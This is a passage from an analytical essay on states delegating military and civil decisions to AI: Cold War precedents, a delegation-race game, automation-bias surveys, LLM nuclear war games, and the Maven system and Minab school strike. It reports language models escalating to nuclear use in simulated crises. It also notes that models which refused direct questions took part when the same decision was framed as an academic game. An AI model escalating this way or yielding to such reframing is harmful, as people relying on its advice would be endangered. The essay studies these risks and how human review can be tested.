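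CIA director William Casey suggested a more practical test in a June 1984 memorandum to the president, in which he disagreed with his own analysts. He pointed to sacrifices the Soviet Union was making, such as ending the army's help with the harvest and converting tractor plants to build tanks. Propaganda alone would not require these, so he took them as a sign that the fear was genuine. By that test, Washington had believed much less firmly in Soviet cybernetics, for which the Kennedy administration set up a panel that met several times and then lapsed.

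Casey's test can measure how strongly a government believes something, but not whether the belief is true. The Soviet Union was moving resources into defence against an American attack that nobody was preparing. Meanwhile, its rivals were overestimating its strength. According to The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?*, Australia's intelligence agency was arguing that the Soviet Union had gained strategic superiority and could be sure of winning a nuclear war, while the KGB's computer was rating the Soviet Union at 45 out of 100.

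## Models and experiments on delegation between rivals

Cold War governments were often wrong about their rivals' computers, so some of the competitive pressure they felt had little basis. The pressure would be harder to dismiss if a rival's machines made better decisions than people. No Cold War state faced such a rival, so the evidence on what would happen in that case comes from arguments, simple games, surveys and simulated crises.

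### Delegate or lose

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI to become more competitive than people at almost all work, including making decisions. A company whose managers insist on checking everything will struggle against one that lets AI decide. They apply the same reasoning to states. A country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation could fall behind countries that give AI more power, and moving first could bring a large advantage. They write that decision-makers who resist this pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

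They also expect leaders to like AI for its own sake. Officials take bribes, form power bases and sometimes refuse orders, while AI systems would do none of this as long as they stayed under control. That would remove the obstacle that stopped OGAS, because a leader who could replace the officials with AI would not need the ministries' consent.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that could arise without any AI rebelling. States treat their citizens tolerably in part because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and administrators. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines could ignore its people in the same way, even if it had chosen each step freely.

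This argument is stronger for companies than for states, because a company that loses its customers closes, while a country that falls behind usually survives for decades. The Soviet Union was behind in computing for most of the Cold War, and nobody has shown that better computers would have saved it. Kulveit and colleagues' passage on geopolitical competition gives no example of a government that lost ground because people kept making its decisions. War can displace a state quickly, though, so the argument is most convincing for the armed forces.

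Critics reply that institutions adopt new technology slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan distinguishes invention, which produces a better model, from innovation, which turns it into a product, and diffusion, the long process in which people and organisations adopt the product and change how they work. He stresses the gap between models and products, and notes that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful. A government can delegate a decision safely only once it has rewritten its procedures, trained its staff and settled who answers for mistakes. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and to spend more of their working time supervising AI.

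The Soviet record supports them. Managers at the Moskvich car works still got most of their information through the old channels years after the computers arrived. But even slow adoption can happen soon enough to matter. The American air force went from a first computer-guided interception in 1951 to a working SAGE centre in 1958, and it had much less to build on than a government has today.

A forum reply, *ai is not normal technology*, makes the logically correct objection that gradual effects do not make AI like earlier technologies. It also argues that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their means of attack. This claim depends on evidence about what the adversaries are doing. Ernest Kolman did not have such evidence in 1954, and the CIA misread the evidence it had in the 1960s.

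*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual disempowerment scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose influence. A lost war, a financial crisis or public anger over one terrible automated decision might interrupt that process.

### A game between two states

A small game with invented numbers illustrates the logic of the delegate-or-lose argument. Two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to hand a decision to machines. Delegating gives a state an advantage that raises its own payoff by 5 and lowers its rival's by 5. Each delegating state's machines also make mistakes, such as false alarms, that lower both states' payoffs by 2.

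If A delegates alone, it gets 5 − 2 = 3, and B gets −5 − 2 = −7. If both delegate, the advantages cancel, and each loses 2 from its own errors and 2 from its rival's.

| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −7, B: 3 |
| **A delegates** | A: 3, B: −7 | A: −4, B: −4 |

If B keeps people in charge, A does better by delegating, since 3 is more than 0. If B delegates, A still does better by delegating, since −4 is more than −7. B reasons the same way, so both delegate and end up with −4, although both would have had 0 if they had kept people in charge. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

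If a delegating state loses 6 instead of 2 through its own machine's errors, delegating alone gives 5 − 6 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets when neither state delegates. Delegating when the rival has done so gives −6 − 2 = −8, which is worse than the −7 from not delegating. Neither state delegates, so both get 0.

In general, a state delegates when the advantage it expects is larger than its losses from its own machines' errors, regardless of the harm to its rival. Improving the machines can therefore make both states worse off. If engineers cut each state's losses from its own machines' errors from 6 to 2, both states start to delegate, and each one's payoff falls from 0 to −4.

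Officials do not know the true advantage, so they act on an estimate. Suppose they believe it is 5 when it is really 1. They delegate, because 5 is more than 2. A state that delegated alone would get 1 − 2 = −1 and might notice its mistake. But if both states make this mistake, their equal advantages cancel and each gets −4. They would get the same result if the advantage were really 5, so neither government can learn from it that its estimate was wrong.

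In this game it makes no difference whether the rival has already delegated, since delegating improves a state's result by 3 either way. News about the rival matters only if falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. Say that getting ahead is worth only 1, while falling behind still costs 5, and that each state again loses 2 through its own errors. Delegating alone now gives 1 − 2 = −1, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. A state that expects its rival to delegate will still do so, to get −4 instead of −7. If q is the probability that the rival delegates, delegating is the better choice when

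3q > 1 − q, which is the same as q > 1/4

A government would therefore delegate if it thought the chance of its rival delegating was more than one in four. Under these conditions, a false intelligence report could start a race, and inspectors could prevent one by showing that the rival was holding back. In the original game, inspections would not help unless somebody also punished the state that delegated.

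Rivals can punish each other if they meet repeatedly. Suppose that in the original game each state holds back until the other delegates, and then delegates permanently. A state that breaks the truce gains 3 this year and loses 4 in every later year. Even a government that gives next year only half the weight of this year would keep the truce, since the break-even weight is 3/7, or about 43 per cent. But the threat of punishment works only if the rival notices the breach, and satellite images cannot show at which level of the delegation scale a program is running.

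The game also treats each state as a single person, so it leaves out a drawback of delegating for some officials, who would lose influence to the machines.

### How readily people take advice

A government might hope to use machines as fast as its rival's while its officials still make the final decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, could make their approval a formality. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for this bias in about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The study appeared in a journal in 2024, but it predates most people's experience with chatbots and is partly out of date.

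Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They did five practice rounds and then ten timed ones. In most of the timed rounds, after giving a first answer, they received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in training, and chose at random whether the suggestion was right.

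People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was right half the time, so it would have contradicted their yes-or-no answers in about half of those rounds. If people hardly ever changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. They had reason to doubt themselves, because they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, barely better than guessing.

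Much of this was deference to advice of any kind, not to machines in particular. People followed a well-tested human slightly more often than a well-tested algorithm, but they preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still in training. People switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds allowed 7 seconds instead of 10 and hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown.

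Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in what participants knew about AI. They estimated that people with the least background changed their answer to follow an algorithm's suggestion 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. This fits their idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident, though the differences are small and only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks on both knowledge questions.

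Training may not be enough to keep officers from relying too much on automation. Horowitz and Kahn recall two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people after errors in automatic tracking and identification. The crews were trained, but their organisation habitually left the system on its automatic settings. The officers who rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could check other sensors more fully than the Patriot crews or the survey's participants could.

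### Does an automatic threat make people back down?

The two-state game assumes that delegating brings an advantage, without explaining why. One possible source is the power to frighten a rival. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear threats to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window cannot swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who hands a nuclear launch to a computer might gain in the same way, because fear would not stop a computer from launching.

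In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read that President Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version he would make the decision himself, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. The table shows how reactions to the automatic threat differed from those to the human one.

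| Sample | Belief that Russia would fire | Support for defying the threat | Fear of a launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 adults, 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 adults, 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, 2024 | No clear difference | 9 points lower | No clear difference |

The members of parliament, the most relevant group, thought Russia about equally likely to fire in both versions, at roughly 39 per cent, yet were less willing to defy the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members were less sure of their estimates for a machine, because nobody can bargain with one, or that backing down from a machine would be easier to explain to voters. Either could be true, but with 117 people and mixed results on three measures, the advantage of automating looks small and uncertain.

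The effect also depends on the rival knowing about the machine. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. Because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, it could not have frightened American leaders in this way.

The study comes close to testing whether delegation spreads from one rival to another, but Schwartz and Horowitz did not ask whether Britain should automate its own weapons in reply. They did ask the public about military spending, and the automatic threat raised support for it no more than the human one did. Support was already high after any explicit threat, so it had little room to rise.

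### Language models as heads of state

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared the decisions of language models and people in a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 214 human participants had military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds and played in 48 teams. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same crisis. Teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. They then learned that it had gone wrong and caused Chinese casualties, and had to plan a response.

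Some teams read that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate, but this made no detectable difference to the human teams' choices. With only about a dozen teams for each combination of conditions, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, it is worrying that the weapon's accuracy did not clearly affect how much people wanted to delegate to it.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than people to let the AI weapon handle targeting, but all three models were also more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. The simulated players agreed with one another too easily, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths in the instructions made no significant difference.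 A team of simulated advisers could therefore match the average human choice but lack the disagreement that makes real advisers useful.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War rivals. Each turn, each model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then acted, but it did not have to do what it had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The 21 games, 12 of them with a deadline, lasted 329 turns in all. The wins below exclude games between copies of the same model.

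| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through simulated accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's move with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

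The rules explain some of this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Making concessions therefore moved a player closer to losing, and civilian deaths did not count in the score. There were no human players for comparison, so the refusal to concede may mainly show that the models could work out how to win.

GPT-5.2's typical highest move on Payne's scale, where 450 marks the use of tactical nuclear weapons, rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Payne wrote deadlines into particular stories instead of testing the same stories with and without them, so differences between the stories may explain part of the rise. Still, anyone who had tested the model only without a deadline would have thought it reliably restrained.

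Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint with a different method. They gave eight models 151 short scenarios written by experts in international relations, varied which country the model advised, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, each model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of their answers, depending on the model.

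GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the models alone do not explain the gap. Part of it comes from counting answers in one study and games in the other. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, independently of the others, would do so at least once in

1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 28 per cent of games

GPT-5.2 did so in 64 per cent of Payne's games. A low rate per decision therefore becomes a substantial one over repeated decisions, and Payne's rules probably account for much of the rest.

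The format of a question can also hide the answer a model would otherwise give. GLM and Gemini refused about 70 per cent of the time when asked whether to join an arms control agreement. Jensen and colleagues then repeated a few of the questions with "None of the above" added as a choice. Across the eight models, 14 of 24 answers on arms control were "None of the above", and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. That is close to the truce in the repeated game, in which each state holds back as long as the other does.

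### From the laboratory to a government

The survey respondents faced no real consequences for misidentifying an aircraft, nor did the models for starting a nuclear war in a game. Leaders facing a real alarm might be far more cautious, as Brezhnev apparently was even in an exercise. Fear could also make them hasty, and an experiment without real danger cannot show which effect is stronger.

Ordinary people can sometimes stand in for officials in experiments. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a comparison of 162 paired experiments in which members of the public and elites reacted in the same direction over 98 per cent of the time. They also note larger gaps on nuclear questions, and the members of parliament in their own study differed from the public on how likely Russia was to fire. For identifying aircraft, Horowitz and Kahn reasonably argue that a low-ranking operator's task is close to the one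 in their survey. But survey respondents don't have to explain a mistake to a superior, as an operator does, or to voters, as a politician does. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries on how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to using lethal force with no human decision. Answers about autonomous lethal force partly followed a pattern of their own, so governments cannot assume that people who accept AI advisers will also accept AI that kills on its own.

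The war games are direct evidence about models that might advise governments, though they are a poor guide to how governments themselves behave. Each result is specific to one version of a model and one set of instructions. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 was usually restrained because its training rewarded harmless answers, but he cannot check this from outside the company. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model given its own documents, tools and instructions may behave differently from the ones they tested.

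Small changes in wording can greatly affect what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a state that could destroy a rival that had no nuclear weapons. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several refused to answer when asked directly about launching a strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A ministry that tested a model by asking it directly could therefore conclude that it would refuse, and then get a recommendation from it in an exercise.

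The models' answers were also inconsistent. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could sometimes get it by asking the same question again.

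## How far states now let AI decide

The people and language models in those experiments faced no consequences for bad choices. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American officers took targeting advice from AI in the war that followed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 within a month, with the help of the Maven Smart System software.

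### What Maven proposes

Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to pick out possible targets. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary that draws on Reuters, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. In March the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding. By September more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to Harper's report from a defence conference, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

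Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven during the attack. According to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story syndicated in the Oman Observer, Claude identified points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets.

Public accounts don't make clear whether officers usually chose from a list of possible targets (level 2 of the delegation scale) or only approved one the software had already chosen (level 3).

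A thousand strikes a day is one every 86 seconds, but each target may have had a longer review, since several teams can work at once and planners could have chosen many of the first day's sites weeks earlier. The later pace is more revealing, because O'Connor's figures imply about 400 targets a day for the rest of the month, with less time to prepare. If checking one site properly took a team four hours, 400 a day would need about 67 teams working around the clock. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small", though he was speaking of such systems in general and gave no figure for this war.

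Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, said in March that AI tools let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". That is a good reason to hurry when the target is a missile launcher that may drive away within the hour, but not when it is a building. O'Connor adds that by July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in late November the war was still going on.

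### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the civilian death toll at 156, including 120 children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that at least 175 people had died.

A person briefed on a preliminary American assessment told CBS News that the United States was probably responsible and had not meant to hit a school. It may have used old intelligence that still showed the area as part of a military installation. Investigators also asked whether AI was to blame. Officials told the New York Times that AI was unlikely to be the cause, and that the strike probably resulted from a common kind of human error in war.

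Later reports gave AI a larger role. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review told Bloomberg that they blamed outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarises the investigation in a partisan newsletter, but the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than the findings. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, was giving his opinion and not describing evidence from the inquiry.

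Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). If a company cannot find out how an army used its model, its assurances about human control can only describe the rules, not what the army did.

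These accounts could all be true, so asking whether a human or a machine made the mistake settles little. If a database still listed the school as part of a base, Maven could have processed that entry as designed, and Palantir could be right that nothing malfunctioned. An officer could have approved the strike, so Petraeus and Amodei could be right as well. The officer could also have trusted the recommendation without looking for a recent picture, which is what "over-reliance on AI" would mean.

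It matters more whether the officer had an independent source to check against, as American officers did during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. An officer who checks a target against the same outdated database will see the same error. A Tomahawk, like SAGE's Bomarc missiles, has no pilot who might notice children in a yard.

### An inquiry nobody can read

According to Reuters (2026), the Pentagon opened a formal command investigation in March, which usually includes sworn statements and can lead to discipline. Cooper, whose own command was under scrutiny, ordered the investigation, but an officer from outside the command ran it. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, this officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since.

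On 13 July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe of the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Associated Press published its reconstruction after 120 days without a final accounting. An American official told AP that the military had known almost immediately that something had struck the school site (AP, 2026). President Trump said that he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us," according to AP. The findings were still secret on 26 November. By contrast, before the end of 1980 two senators had published an account of what went wrong in that June's false alarms.

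Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Checking can put people's jobs at risk. According to the same Egypt Independent story, a Defense Intelligence Agency review of earlier strikes on Iran's nuclear sites undermined Trump's description of their success. The review angered the White House, and the agency's director later lost his job.

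*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) is the most relevant study of results so far. It examined early American experiments with AI in targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. AI may not have caused the rise, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed. Still, the finding weakens any claim that better software by itself makes war safer for civilians. Palantir has lately made civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

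### Proposed limits on targeting software

Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons that select targets, but has never clearly defined the phrase. In June 2026 the Senate's armed services committee approved a draft defence bill intended to define it. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the bill would require operators to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The military would also have to record how the system selected targets and log failures and near misses.

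The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It also assigns the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has asked to cut by two thirds, so even if the rules are good, there could be few people to apply them.

A separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. It covers weapon systems that use AI to "recommend" targets, so it might apply to Maven, though lawyers could argue that Maven is planning software and not part of a weapon. Neither proposal was law by mid-October, when only the full House and the Senate committee had passed versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

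### Nuclear weapons: a narrow promise

Governments have been far more willing to rule out AI in nuclear launches than in ordinary strikes. On 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A month later Congress wrote a similar principle into law. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) notes the similarity. The statements and laws differ in scope.

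| Text | What must stay in human hands | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US–Chinese statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing in law, and neither side can inspect the other |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | Carrying out the president's decision | American policy, with no penalty or duty to report |
| French–British affirmation | Every action critical to informing or executing the decision | The two governments' own stated policy |
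| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system | Nothing in law, because the General Assembly can only recommend |
| Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 | Any decision to launch or detonate | American forces, if Congress passes it |

The American and Chinese promise rules out a machine that launches by itself. The Soviet Union considered such a trigger for Perimeter and apparently never adopted it, so the two countries have given up something that even the most tempted government of the Cold War did not want. The promise still allows a machine at level 2 or 3. An AI could assess a warning, recommend a response and prepare the order, and a president with a few minutes to decide would comply with the rule by approving it.

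The false alarms of the Cold War began at the warning stage, long before anyone had to decide on a launch. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early-warning networks. It calls for care and says that AI should not compromise the checks that a command is genuine, but it does not mention the assessment of an attack. The French–British wording is better on this point because it covers the information behind the decision. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban the military from using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, but the Senate draft would not.

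The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further than any of the national texts. It demands human control over the command and communications systems themselves, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines that put this into practice. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but no nuclear-weapon state voted for it (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). Four of those states had already promised some form of human control, so they probably objected more to the wider scope and the call to publish doctrines than to the principle of human control.

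At a UN conference in December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### A minister and a lawmaker

Civil governments have announced more delegation to AI than they have carried out. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI "minister" named Diella and gave it responsibility for public procurement, promising tenders free of corruption. Until then Diella had been a level 1 assistant on the government's website, helping people obtain official documents. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a politician was still accountable for it.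 Rama said decisions on tenders would move out of the ministries step by step. At the launch the government did not explain who could review or overturn an award.

Even a program that chose every winner itself would control only part of a tender. Suppose a city wants 20 buses, and an official who favours one supplier requires them to be exactly 11.7 metres long. If only that supplier makes such a bus, even a program that can't be bribed will choose that supplier. The official has distorted the information the program relies on. Soviet factory managers similarly misled planners by padding their requests for steel. Letting a machine choose the winner would help prevent bribes at that stage, but could shift bribery to the stage where officials write the requirements.

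The United Arab Emirates has described a larger role for AI, though it is still at level 2. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that would use AI to connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services, and to suggest amendments. The government forecast that this would shorten lawmaking by up to 70 per cent. Two months later it announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, with no vote and no power to bind ministers to its advice.

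The country's federal assembly can only advise, so fewer people can challenge a draft law than in a parliamentary state. If ministers come to accept the system's drafts by habit, no elected chamber has the power to stop them. Checking a law is also slow, because its worst effects may take years to appear.

### Rivalry as a reason

American officials often justify military AI by the need to win. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised a new era of American dominance through an "AI-first" strategy. Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that President Trump speaks of a "race" for global dominance in AI. These statements are better evidence of what officials think will persuade people than of why they act. Iran had no targeting system known to rival Maven, so fear of falling behind Iran cannot explain Maven's use there. Fear of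 falling behind China is a more plausible motive for buying the system.

The United States voted for a general UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. Its rivalry with China had changed little between the votes, but it had a new government. The American delegation objected that the 2025 text risked a global regime of "centralized control over a critical technology". That resolution's main practical step was three days of informal talks in Geneva, held in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls them the first such gathering under UN auspices.

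According to the United Nations, the 2025 resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi joined the United States in opposing it, and China neither opposed it nor abstained. The United States would have given up nothing by taking part in the talks, just as China gave up nothing by voting for them.

The restraint on nuclear launches is weaker evidence than it seems that rivals can agree on limits, as is the Senate committee's Republican majority accepting the launch ban in a draft written largely by Democrats. A state that can retaliate from submarines gains little by automating its launch decision and risks its own destruction if the machine errs, so in the delegation game it should hold back whatever its rival does. Targeting software offers a clear advantage, and its mistakes mostly harm other people. The great powers have accepted no comparable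 limit on it. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) likewise blames rivalry and uneven commitments for the weakness of the nuclear resolution.

### Four comparisons with the Cold War

How far earlier governments delegated seems to have depended on how quickly they needed an answer, whether the machine threatened the officials who had to approve it, and how easily somebody could check its output. The entries below are judgements, and the details of a particular system could change any of them.

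| Present case | Nearest earlier case | Need for speed | Threat to officials' power | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | SAGE | High for moving targets, low for buildings | Low | Fair with new images, poor at 400 targets a day |
| AI in nuclear warning | The alarms of 1979–80 | Very high | Low if it only advises | Good while separate sensors report separately |
| Albania's Diella | OGAS | Low | High if it really awards contracts | Easy for prices, hard for biased requirements |
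| Emirati lawmaking | Gosplan's computers | Low | Low while ministers decide | Slow |

Maven has spread fastest because commanders lose nothing by using it. The same was true of the officers of SAGE, but not of the ministries that faced OGAS. The analysts who once checked targets by hand could lose work to Maven, but they could not veto its purchase.

Albania has the closest modern equivalent of OGAS, except that Glushkov had to persuade ministers, while Rama is in charge of his. If officials keep control of contract awards, that would suggest that a strong patron is not enough. If Diella does take them over, Peters's view that OGAS failed because nobody restrained rival agencies would look stronger.

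Nuclear warning is the most worrying use of AI in the table, because a program that merges all the sources would take away the separate reports that officers relied on in 1980. A designer could keep the raw reports visible beside the program's assessment. The rules on human control ought to require this, but none of the texts above mentions it.

### What the public cannot see

Secrecy hides ordinary military uses of AI as well as the most advanced ones. Central Command declined to tell reporters whether AI had any role at Minab, citing the investigation, and then withheld the investigation's report. The nuclear-armed states have not opened their command systems to outsiders, so nobody can confirm that they keep the promises they have made. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes international discussion of military AI growing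 in breadth and depth in 2025, but none of that discussion gave anyone the right to inspect.

Formal approval is harder still to judge from outside. Suppose officers approve 998 of every 1,000 targets that a system proposes. The system may almost always be right, or the officers may be approving its proposals without checking them, and the approval rate would be the same. An army could find out by secretly adding 50 sites that it knows to be wrong, such as a former barracks that is now a clinic. If the officers reject 45, their approval is a real check. If they reject two, a system officially at level 3 is operating close to level 5.

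A test like that would also protect against the opposite mistake of assuming that people are the safer judges. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members under pressure reported that it was descending towards them.
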